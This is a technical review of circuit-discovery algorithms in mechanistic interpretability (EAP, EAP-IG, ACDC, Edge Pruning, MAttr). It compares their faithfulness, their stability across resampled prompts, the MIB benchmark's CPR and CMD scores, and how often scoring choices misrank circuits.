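Random circuits remain far worse than UGS circuits, so the constants can't produce the behaviour on their own. But they do help, as random circuits have a lower KL divergence under optimal ablation than under any other ablation type, even though Li and Janson fitted these constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000. The short fitting may be why the UGS circuit on Greater-Than has a lower KL divergence under counterfactual ablation than under optimal ablation, since the order was the opposite in the main experiment.

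The random circuits don't test whether constants can repair a nearly complete circuit. In the three-token example, circuit A separates the two answers perfectly but raises the third word's logit by three. If an ablated component can lower that logit by a constant three, the KL divergence falls from 1.01 to 0, while the logit difference stays perfect and the circuit's own edges don't change. Optimal ablation can thus bring KL divergence closer to logit difference, because it supplies the part of the missing contribution that is the same on every prompt.

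Whether this counts as cheating depends on whether the task includes predicting that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues say that the choice of ablation determines this.

The same issue affects Li and Janson's main argument that optimal ablation is the better way to score circuits. On IOI, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-found one had only 29% lower KL divergence under optimal ablation. Under the other ablations, even smaller circuits had 84–85% lower KL divergence than the hand-found one. They take this as support for optimal ablation, because careful manual work should have found the important components. But the fitted constants might also be making up for what the hand-found circuit is missing. Removing an edge known to be essential and refitting the constants would help distinguish these explanations.

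### How much EAP-IG circuits vary

Most of the comparisons so far ran each algorithm on one set of prompts, so some of the gaps between algorithms could be due to chance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) reran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset, drawn from the original prompts with replacement. Overlap is again the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

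For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average overlap was 0.67, which is the overlap between two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges. For IOI and Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, the averages were between 0.33 and 0.42. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task they report, only subject-verb agreement (SVA) in GPT-2 small passed, and its circuit seems to have been a single edge.

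These figures don't transfer easily to other studies. Most of the circuits had fewer than 35 edges, while those compared in earlier studies usually have hundreds. Many of the Llama circuits also didn't work. On IOI they disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts, and the instability of failed circuits is weak evidence about how stable working ones are.

Méloux and colleagues attribute the instability to variation in the edges' effects across prompts. In GPT-2 small, they ablated edges one at a time and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts leaves a standard error of about 3% of the mean, which matters mostly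 for edges close to the cutoff.

They also varied the replacement value while keeping EAP-IG as the algorithm. The table gives the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's, with the number of edges in brackets. The last column gives the standard deviation of that share for EAP-IG across the resampled datasets.

| Model and task | EAP, corrupted prompt | EAP-IG, corrupted prompt | EAP-IG, mean | EAP-IG, mean at each position | Standard deviation |
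| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.10 (12) | 0.11 (20) | 0.12 (20) | 0.14 (21) | 0.03 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.20 (23) | 0.20 (16) | 0.19 (28) | 0.41 (33) | 0.02 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.69 (3) | 0.69 (7) | 0.72 (7) | 0.82 (6) | 0.05 |
| Llama Instruct, SVA | 0.76 (18) | 0.75 (25) | 0.73 (24) | 0.73 (22) | 0.03 |

The gap between EAP and EAP-IG is never more than 0.01, well within the noise. Changing the ablation can matter far more. On Greater-Than, using a separate mean at each token position doubled the error, an increase of about nine standard deviations.

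Part of this effect comes from scoring rather than from the search. On IOI in Llama Instruct, another run found the same six-edge circuit as the one in the table, using corrupted prompts. The circuit's error was 0.69 in that run and 0.82 in the table, so the ablation must have changed the score.

The edges changed much more in some cases than in others. In GPT-2 small, switching from corrupted prompts to ordinary means left all 20 IOI edges unchanged. On Greater-Than in Llama Instruct, the overlap between the two circuits was only 0.57, but the larger circuit's 28 edges included all 16 of the smaller one's. On IOI in the same model, the circuits found with corrupted prompts and with position-specific means shared just two edges.

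Méloux and colleagues also report KL divergences, but these are hard to reconcile with the errors, which are safer to use. For IOI in Llama Instruct, the average KL divergence is about 0.00001. With an average that low, no token's probability on a typical prompt would differ from the full model's by more than about 0.002, yet the circuits gave a different answer on most prompts.

### A more stable version of EAP-IG

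Wu and colleagues propose a small change to the formula to make EAP-IG's circuits more stable. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if an edge's signal changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change in the signal during that step:

$$\Delta^{\mathrm{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (a^{k+1} - a^k)^\top\, \nabla_a L(x^k)$$

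Here $x^k$ is the blended input after $k$ of $K$ steps, and $a^k$ is the edge's signal at that point. Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second. The output rises by 2 per unit of signal until the signal reaches 0.9 and then stays flat, so the true change in output is 1.8. EAP-IG averages the gradients 2 and 0 and gives a score of 1, while CEAP gives $2 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 1.8$.

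They prove that the exact, continuous form of this score ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that the score behind EAP-IG may not. The proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in a real transformer, because later components mix the branches in more complicated ways.

To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and SVA) and compared the circuits found on each set in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while the two methods were about equally faithful. CEAP therefore looks like a better choice for someone who cares about which edges are in the circuit, but it wouldn't rank higher on faithfulness.

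More consistent scoring can't remove variation that comes from the prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each SVA prompt in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group had almost no overlap with those from the other. A comparison of algorithms may therefore depend on its mix of templates. This could help explain why Edge Pruning's lead in KL divergence on IOI was much larger with 30 templates than with one.

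### Which gaps are larger than the noise?

Performance can be stable even when edges are unstable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits with different edges can do the same job. To check that their tests could have detected a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for each rule. In those models, the circuits differed in both their edges and what they computed.

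Variation in edges is therefore a bigger problem for rankings by AUC than for rankings by faithfulness. The overlap figures for EAP-IG can't be converted into error bars for the AUC tables in the 2023 ACDC study, so the small gaps in those tables could still be noise.

Some gaps in faithfulness are clearly larger than the measured noise. With 200 IOI prompts, the gap in KL divergence between Edge Pruning and ACDC was about 20 times the variation across Edge Pruning's random starting points. That variation doesn't include the effect of drawing new prompts, but this effect would have to be very large to close the gap.

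Faithfulness scores can also be noisy because a few prompts with extreme values can shift the average. Wu and colleagues found one SVA prompt that missed a perfect score by 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and by about 80 with a larger one. In an average over 1,000 prompts, that prompt alone would add 0.08 to the error, nearly as much as EAP-IG's lead of about 0.1 over EAP in small Greater-Than circuits. Averaging the model's and the circuit's effects across prompts before dividing mostly avoids this problem.

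The most direct way to test a gap between two algorithms would be to run both on the same resampled prompts and measure how much the difference between their scores varies. If a hard set of prompts lowers both scores equally, the difference stays the same. Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap results cover only EAP-IG, so they show how much its score varies but not how much its lead over another algorithm does.

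## The MIB benchmark: two scores from one logit-difference curve

Mueller and colleagues built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to make comparisons easier to trust by testing every algorithm on the same prompts with the same scoring code. Its circuit track always uses logit difference, and replaces removed signals with signals from corrupted prompts. It computes two scores from the logit difference. One is higher for circuits that do the task well, and the other is better for circuits that behave like the model, so an algorithm can come first on one and last on the other.

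### Models, tasks and faithfulness

The track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (MCQA), and grade-school science questions from the easy and challenge sets of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark keeps only the pairs of model and task where the model gets at least 75% right. That leaves 12 pairs, and GPT-2 small appears only on IOI.

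IOI has 1,000 public test prompts and 1,000 hidden ones with different names and objects. MCQA has only 50 of each, so small score differences on MCQA mean little.

An entrant submits a score for every edge. The benchmark builds nine circuits from the top-ranked edges, ranging in size from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and scores each by the normalised faithfulness $\Phi$ that Hanna and colleagues used. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it matches the fully corrupted one. The wrong answer in the logit difference is the right answer to the corrupted prompt, so a circuit with no preference between the two answers can still score around 0.5, as on Capital-Country.

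### CPR and CMD

Let $C_k$ be the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 \Phi(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - \Phi(C_k)|\,dk$$

Higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. The benchmark approximates both areas from the nine circuits and the full model.

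Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the fully corrupted one has 0. Three algorithms each produce one circuit with 20% of the edges and another with 50%, and straight lines join each algorithm's points.

| Algorithm | Logit difference at 20% | Logit difference at 50% | CPR | CMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Y | 4 | 8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Z | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

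Y scores best on CPR because its larger circuit has twice the full model's logit difference. On CMD, Y scores worse than X and the same as Z, whose larger circuit doesn't do the task at all.

If $U$ is the area between the curve and 1 where the curve is below 1, and $O$ is the area between them where it is above 1, then CPR is $1 - U + O$ and CMD is $U + O$. If no curve exceeds 1, the two scores add up to 1 for every algorithm, so they rank the algorithms in the same order. Any difference between the two rankings on a single set of circuits therefore comes from curves that rise above 1.

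Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because researchers use "faithfulness" to mean two things. Some want the part of the model that makes it good at a task, and others want the smallest part that reproduces its behaviour, including its failures. ACDC dropped negative heads when it maximised logit difference, so CMD looks like the better score for someone who wants to explain the model.

CMD still compares only two logits, so circuit A in the three-token example would count as perfect. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a ranking would stay the same under KL divergence.

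Faithfulness also can't show whether a circuit is a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran EAP-IG in Llama on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in a box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as good as the circuits found on each task alone. Yet those two single-task circuits hardly worked on each other's task.

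The scores also depend mostly on circuits far larger than the ones people usually study. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten points on the curve (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%) and the trapezoidal rule that joins them. The five smallest circuits, which have up to roughly 650 edges in GPT-2 small, together carry about 3.4% of the weight. The points at 20%, 50% and 100% carry 85%. The full model contributes 0.25 to every algorithm's CPR, which is why even a random order of edges scores about 0.25.

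### Two rankings of the same edges

An edge with a positive attribution score raises the logit difference, and one with a negative score lowers it. For CPR, the benchmark ranks edges by signed score, so negative edges, which would reduce the area under the curve, come last. For CMD, it ranks edges by absolute score, because a circuit meant to match the model also needs the edges that lower the logit difference.

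Published CPR and CMD figures for the same algorithm therefore usually describe different circuits. If both were computed on the same set of circuits, CMD would be at least the distance between CPR and 1. EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so its CMD would be at least 0.85, but its published CMD is 0.03.

The same check helps with later papers such as *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026). For most of its EAP-IG results, the CMD and CPR add up to about 1, such as 0.03 and 0.97, so those circuits hardly overshoot. One result, a CMD of 0.00 with a CPR of 1.50, is possible only if the two scores come from different circuits.

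The original version of EAP ranks the negative heads on IOI highly, but the signed version used for CPR puts them at the bottom.

### EAP, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning

Each cell gives CPR and then CMD, and a dash means there is no score. The scores come from the tables in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The arithmetic row averages addition and subtraction. The last column is an entry by Mondorf and colleagues, who started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores.

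| Task and model | EAP, mean | EAP, optimal | EAP, corrupted prompt | EAP-IG | Edge Pruning from EAP-IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.95 / 0.30 | 1.20 / 0.03 | 1.85 / 0.03 | 2.37 / 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.71 / 0.18 | 0.70 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.68 / 0.25 | – | 1.29 / 0.06 | 3.20 / 0.04 | – |
| IOI, Llama | 0.98 / 0.04 | – | 0.85 / 0.01 | 2.08 / 0.01 | – |
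| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.35 / 0.07 | – | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.00 | – |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.85 / 0.07 | 1.16 / 0.08 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 0.33 / 0.20 | – | 1.49 / 0.08 | 1.64 / 0.06 | – |
| MCQA, Llama | 0.13 / 0.16 | – | 1.00 / 0.09 | 1.05 / 0.14 | – |
| ARC easy, Gemma | 0.26 / 0.22 | – | 1.08 / 0.04 | 1.53 / 0.04 | – |
| ARC easy, Llama | 0.34 / 0.28 | – | 0.80 / 0.11 | 1.04 / 0.11 | – |
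| ARC challenge, Llama | 0.80 / 0.20 | – | 0.82 / 0.18 | 0.98 / 0.22 | – |

Arad and colleagues describe all of these as scores on the hidden test prompts, but the baseline scores match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public prompts. Small gaps between a baseline and a new entry may therefore come from the difference in prompts.

When both methods use corrupted prompts for ablation, EAP-IG beats EAP on CPR in all 11 combinations of model and task. On CMD, EAP-IG wins four and ties four, while EAP wins on MCQA in Qwen and Llama and on the ARC challenge set in Llama. The gap on MCQA in Qwen is 0.01 with 50 test prompts, so only the two Llama results deserve much attention. EAP-IG's lead thus depends a good deal on circuits that do the task better than the full model.

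The ranking of ordinary EAP-IG and the version that blends activations also depends on the score. On MCQA in Qwen, the version that blends activations has a worse CPR (0.77 against 1.16) but a better CMD (0.05 against 0.08).

Edge Pruning raises CPR substantially on IOI in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen it adds only 0.08 on IOI and nothing on MCQA. Its CMD is always within 0.01 of EAP-IG's. These comparisons test Edge Pruning only as a way of refining another algorithm's scores.

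The benchmark's own baselines include only two of the five algorithms that the earlier comparisons tested, EAP and EAP-IG. ACDC, SP and Edge Pruning are missing, probably because of the compute they would take. They need a new run for each circuit size, and the benchmark needs nine sizes for each of 12 pairs. The baselines do include exact patching of single edges, which takes about as much compute as one ACDC search, but its CPR scores cover only the two smallest models, GPT-2 small and Qwen. Exact patching scores higher than EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 1.85) but lower on both tasks in Qwen.

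The benchmark's omission of ACDC is an important gap. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC's circuits kept most of the model's accuracy at sizes where EAP-IG's circuits kept almost none. Those sizes have very little weight in the benchmark's scores.

### Corrupted prompts, means and optimal constants

The three EAP columns differ only in the replacement value EAP uses during the search. Searching with corrupted prompts gives a better CMD than searching with means in all 11 rows, and a better CPR in nine. In the other two rows, IOI in Qwen and in Llama, searching with means gives the better CPR.

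In Qwen, EAP with corrupted prompts has a CPR of 0.26 on IOI, no better than a random order of edges. Using means or optimal constants instead gives about 0.7. On CMD, though, corrupted prompts give the best score of the three. With corrupted prompts, EAP seems to find edges that matter but get many of their signs wrong, which would badly damage a ranking by signed score and do less harm to a ranking by absolute score.

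On IOI, the ranking of optimal and mean ablation also depends on whether CPR or CMD is used. In GPT-2 small, optimal ablation is much better on CPR (0.95 against 0.29) but 0.01 worse on CMD. In Qwen, it is 0.01 worse on CPR and 0.02 better on CMD. Only the CPR gap in GPT-2 small is large enough to take seriously.

These results are weak evidence that corrupted prompts are the best ablation in general, because the benchmark also uses them to score every circuit. When EAP used means or optimal constants, it selected circuits under one ablation and the benchmark scored them under another. Optimal ablation then loses its main advantage, because the benchmark doesn't use the fitted constants when it scores the circuit.

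A separate test on an InterpBench model gives the opposite order. It measures agreement with the planted circuit, so higher is better. EAP scores 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with corrupted prompts. EAP-IG scores 0.71, although its version with blended activations has the highest score, 0.81. One model is too few to establish an order, but the ablation that scores best when circuits have to reproduce behaviour doesn't score best at recovering the known edges.

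### Too many negative edges

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the 2025 shared task, which the BlackboxNLP workshop ran on the benchmark. One team, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how to select edges from them. In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, they argue that ranking edges by absolute score, as the benchmark does for CMD, can include too many negative edges. The circuit then suppresses the right answer more than the full model does, which makes it less faithful.

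They set a minimum share $r$ of edges with positive scores. For a circuit of up to $k$ edges, they first take the $\lceil rk \rceil$ edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the remaining places by absolute score. On the validation prompts for IOI in GPT-2 small, this cut CMD from 0.041 to 0.022. But it helped on only three of the six pairs of model and task and hurt on the other three, even though they chose $r$ separately for each pair, so ranking by absolute score is a problem only in some cases.

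The scores of some edges also change sign depending on the prompts. Across ten resampled training sets, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores in GPT-2 small on IOI had both positive and negative scores. Keeping only edges with a consistent sign improved CPR on all six pairs but worsened CMD on four. On IOI in Qwen, CPR improved from 2.26 to 2.62, but CMD became 11 times worse, going from 0.025 to 0.285.

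The third change replaced the greedy search for a connected circuit with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest possible total score. Its total score was clearly higher than the greedy search's, but its faithfulness was only slightly better. This suggests that the edge scores are the main weakness and that better ways of selecting edges will gain little.

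On the public test prompts, their chosen combination for CMD improved four of the six pairs by at most 0.003 and worsened the other two by up to 0.010. These differences are smaller than the discrepancies between papers. For ordinary EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma, Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.62, while Arad and colleagues report 3.20. Rankings of algorithms therefore shouldn't rely on comparing CPRs from different papers.

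In the final results, Arad and colleagues single out Nikankin and colleagues' entry for its CMD and Mondorf and colleagues' entry for its CPR. Mondorf and colleagues' entry averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, and it had a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small. But on MCQA in Llama, Nikankin and colleagues' entry beat EAP-IG on CPR (1.22 against 1.05) and did much worse on CMD (0.45 against 0.14).

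### Standings in late 2026

By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) led the benchmark's public leaderboard, which ranks entries by their scores on the hidden prompts. Its edge circuits had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

MAttr learns one score $s_i$ for each edge. Every training step picks a circuit size $k$ at random, with all sizes equally likely, and converts the scores to mask values

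$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the mask values add up to $k$. As in Edge Pruning, a mask value between 0 and 1 blends the clean and corrupted signals. The step then adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. All sizes share one set of scores, so a single run gives a full ranking and needs no sparsity penalty.

This training objective is almost the same as CPR, except that training uses partial masks. Faithfulness increases linearly with logit difference, and CPR averages it over circuit sizes on a linear scale, as MAttr does when it draws $k$ uniformly. MAttr is therefore a very good optimizer of CPR, but its lead is much weaker evidence that its circuits resemble the model. An average CPR of 5.6 implies an average CMD of at least 4.6 for the same circuits, while random edges have a CMD of about 0.73.

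Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because overshoot at some circuit sizes can make up for failure at others, and because it gives small circuits so little weight. They add a score called compactness, which measures how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so overshoot can't raise it. MAttr did well on compactness too, but integrated gradients sometimes beat it. Drawing $k$ so that small circuits came up more often put MAttr ahead on compactness but lowered its CPR somewhat.

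They also compared MAttr with two older mask-learning methods, one of which, Node Pruning, is similar to Conmy and colleagues' adaptation of SP. When trained at a single sparsity, both did well on CPR but worse on compactness than a simple one-gradient method. Training them at many sparsities took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr, and they still didn't match it.

In October, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared MAttr's released circuits on CMD with a new method, JuntaLearner, designed to address a weakness of scoring components one at a time. In the IOI circuit, backup heads take over when the main name-moving heads are ablated, so ablating the main heads alone changes little. The main heads therefore scored only 0.14, while the backups scored 0.74. When the researchers held later components at their clean values, so that the backups could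 not compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

JuntaLearner samples sets of components, replaces all their signals with corrupted ones and measures how far the logit difference falls. It learns which components to sample, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. It can also hold later components fixed, but doing so lowered its scores in GPT-2 small and Llama, so most of its benefit in those models must come from testing components in sets.

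The comparison used circuits of whole components on the public test prompts, with one untuned JuntaLearner run for each of the 12 pairs. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but JuntaLearner did better on CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the sum of $1 - \text{CMD}$ over the 12 pairs was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92 respectively.

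The reversal probably comes from how each method is trained. MAttr corrupts everything outside the circuit and maximizes the circuit's logit difference. JuntaLearner corrupts the circuit itself and maximizes the loss, so its training doesn't directly favor circuits that outperform the model when run alone.

JuntaLearner has a better CMD than MAttr, but EAP-IG's edge circuits do better still, averaging about 0.06 over the same 12 pairs. The comparison is uneven, because a circuit of whole components has to include all their outgoing edges, and EAP-IG gets a separate absolute ranking for CMD. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues didn't run edge-level EAP-IG on the benchmark, so their result doesn't show that JuntaLearner beats it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a replacement for EAP-IG's gradients on edges in Llama, and reports CMD scores but no CPR to compare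 with MAttr's.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues summarise the curve in a third way, which changes the order again. They cap faithfulness at 1 and average it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so overshoot adds nothing to the score and small circuits count for more. MAttr beat JuntaLearner on this score across the benchmark's faithfulness curves because its circuits became faithful at smaller sizes. MAttr's poor CMD therefore obscures its ability to find enough of the model to do the task with few components. As the circuit grows, MAttr also keeps adding components that help the model and leaves out those that hurt its performance.

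## The 2026 misranking study: fixed circuits, changing scores

MIB measures every circuit with logit difference and corrupted prompts, so it can't show how rankings would change under another measure or ablation. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested this by collecting fixed circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP and changing only how they scored them. They used KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference, each under resample, mean and zero ablation. For some groups of circuits, changing either the measure or the ablation reversed the order of every pair.

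The study compares either two circuits from the same algorithm or one discovered circuit and the reference circuit for the task. These comparisons test whether the scores can be trusted to rank circuits. They give only indirect evidence about which algorithm is best, because the study never compares circuits from different algorithms.

### The circuits and held-out agreement

Ten of the fourteen tasks come from InterpBench. The other four, IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym, use pretrained language models. In Acronym, GPT-2 small must produce the initials of a phrase, and the published circuit consists of eight attention heads. Each algorithm ran 30 times per task, each time on a different set of 100 prompts. The researchers took one circuit from each run, 1,680 in total, and made each the same size as the reference circuit so that none could score better just by being larger.

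Scoring used two further sets of 100 prompts. The validation set supplied the score under test, $F$, which could be any of the three measures under any of the three ablations. The held-out set supplied a fixed measure of quality, $Q$, the share of prompts on which the circuit $S$ gives the same answer as the full model $M$:

$$Q(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_S(x) = \hat{y}_M(x)\}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the chosen answer. On Greater-Than, $Q$ instead counts any valid year as correct, even if the model would have chosen another. The researchers always calculated $Q$ with resample ablation and repeated the calculation with three assignments of replacement prompts.

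A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with the higher $Q$ gets the worse score. If $B$ is the better circuit and $W$ the worse one,

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

$Q$ stays the same while $F$ changes, so if one score ranks a pair correctly and another misranks it, the pair's order has reversed.

$Q$ doesn't obviously favour either main output measure. As with KL divergence, a circuit scores higher for matching the model but not for outperforming it. $Q$ also seems to be unaffected by words that aren't candidate answers, as logit difference is, at least on IOI, where badly damaged circuits still agree with the model about half the time.

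In principle, a circuit also scores higher on $Q$ when it repeats the model's mistakes, but GPT-2 small makes so few on IOI that this hardly affects the score. Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team, used mean ablation to test the published circuit and the circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. All four gave the model's answer on at least 97.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on at most 41.7% of those it got wrong. A circuit can therefore have a $Q$ close to 100% without explaining why the model fails.

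An earlier version of Geng and colleagues' paper gives these mean values of $Q$, in percent, from ten runs per algorithm:

| Task | Published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 99.0 | 90.7 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 58.8 |
| Greater-Than | 99.7 | 96.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 59.9 |
| Docstring | 34.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 35.6 |
| Acronym | 87.7 | 84.5 | 83.0 | 85.2 | 23.8 |

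ACDC ranks first on three of the four tasks. Edge-SP ranks last on those three but first on Docstring. Its lead there means little, because every Docstring circuit, including the published one, disagrees with the model on about two thirds of prompts.

The table also understates Edge-SP's performance and may overstate ACDC's. The earlier version stopped both after five minutes, and ACDC's circuits for IOI and Greater-Than differed in size from the published ones. The final version allowed 30 minutes, which was enough for Edge-SP to finish training on IOI, Greater-Than and Acronym. At least half of its Greater-Than circuits then came within five points of the published circuit, so the 59.9% probably reflects unfinished searches.

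### How often KL divergence prefers the worse circuit

The next table gives the percentage of pairs that KL divergence misranked in the final version. Each pair consists of two circuits that the same algorithm found for the same language-model task.

| Algorithm | Resample | Mean | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
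| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

A score unrelated to $Q$ would misrank about half of all pairs that aren't tied. KL divergence does much better with resampling, but with zero ablation it is close to guessing. Within a single task it can be worse than guessing. On IOI with mean ablation, it ranked the worse EAP-IG circuit higher in 271 of 435 pairs.

Edge-SP has the lowest misranking rate with resampling, but this doesn't show that it is the best algorithm, because the rate depends heavily on how much an algorithm's circuits differ from one another. If all 30 runs give circuits of nearly equal quality, even a good score will often order them wrongly, so the algorithm's consistency will give it a high misranking rate. Edge-SP's circuits vary a lot on some tasks. On Acronym, one pair differed by 66 points of $Q$, yet KL divergence with zeros still ranked the worse circuit higher.

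Most of the failures with resampling involve tiny gaps in $Q$. On tasks with one answer per prompt, $Q$ is computed from 300 trials (100 prompts with three replacements each), so the smallest possible gap is a third of a percentage point. Geng and colleagues counted every gap larger than rounding error, and the median gap among misranked pairs was 0.67 points, or two trials out of 300. For a circuit that agrees with the model 98% of the time, the standard error from using only 100 prompts is about 1.4 points. Testing both circuits on the same prompts makes the gap between them less noisy than that, but a different set of prompts could still easily reverse a gap of two trials.

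The failures with zeros are more serious:

| Ablation | Misranked pairs | Median gap in $Q$ | Pairs with a gap of at least 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resample | 959 | 0.67 | 36 |
| Mean | 1,467 | 1.00 | 136 |
| Zero | 2,192 | 1.67 | 506 |

KL divergence with resampling thus rarely ranks a much worse circuit higher. The 7.8-point gap between EAP and ACDC on IOI in the earlier version is larger than the gaps in nearly all the pairs it misranked. If this carries over to pairs from different algorithms, KL divergence with resampling should usually detect a large difference between two algorithms, and the misrankings matter mainly when the algorithms are close.

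However, the comparison of ablations isn't neutral, because $Q$ itself uses resampling. A circuit that copes well with signals from other prompts will tend to do well on both $Q$ and any score that uses resampling. If Geng and colleagues had calculated $Q$ with zeros, scores that use zeros might have come out best. They acknowledge that $Q$ depends on this choice, which is hard to avoid because running a circuit requires putting something on the missing edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats resampling as giving an upper bound on how well a circuit performs alone. On that view, $Q$ could overstate a circuit's quality, and it would still depend on the ablation.

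Comparisons between output measures under one ablation are safer, because there $Q$ has no built-in preference for one side.

### KL divergence against logit difference

Geng and colleagues scored the same pairs with all three measures. These are the misranking rates in percent, pooled over the four algorithms. For InterpBench, the reference is the planted circuit.

| Models | Pair | Measure | Resample | Mean | Zero |
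| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | Two discovered circuits | KL divergence | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| Language models | Two discovered circuits | Logit difference | 16.4 | 27.0 | 38.2 |
| Language models | Two discovered circuits | Probability difference | 17.6 | 30.4 | 39.9 |
| Language models | Discovered and reference | KL divergence | 18.4 | 48.5 | 29.8 |
| Language models | Discovered and reference | Logit difference | 22.2 | 33.2 | 51.5 |
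| Language models | Discovered and reference | Probability difference | 17.6 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| InterpBench | Two discovered circuits | KL divergence | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.9 |
| InterpBench | Two discovered circuits | Logit difference | 21.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| InterpBench | Two discovered circuits | Probability difference | 7.4 | 10.5 | 26.9 |
| InterpBench | Discovered and reference | KL divergence | 4.6 | 9.8 | 44.1 |
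| InterpBench | Discovered and reference | Logit difference | 27.4 | 25.1 | 47.5 |
| InterpBench | Discovered and reference | Probability difference | 3.4 | 15.4 | 51.0 |

For two discovered circuits in a language model, the choice of ablation affects the misranking rate far more than the choice of measure. Switching from resampling to zero ablation more than doubles the rate for every measure, while under each ablation the three measures' rates are within four percentage points of each other.

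The two measures have similar misranking rates, but they often misrank different pairs. Over all three ablations, KL divergence misranked 4,618 of the 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits and logit difference misranked 4,334, but only 2,317 were misranked by both. Exactly one measure was wrong in about 27% of all these comparisons, and in those cases switching measures would almost always reverse the order of the pair. Exactly one was wrong in 47% of comparisons with the published circuit.

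All three measures can also agree on the wrong order. They did so in 1,354 of the comparisons between discovered circuits, and 144 of those had a gap of at least five points.

The definition of logit difference probably explains some of its failures. For each task, Geng and colleagues average the logits of all correct answers and subtract the average over all wrong ones. Like MIB's CPR, this score has the weakness that a higher value always counts as better, even if it exceeds the full model's. $Q$ does not increase with the margin once a circuit's answer is correct.

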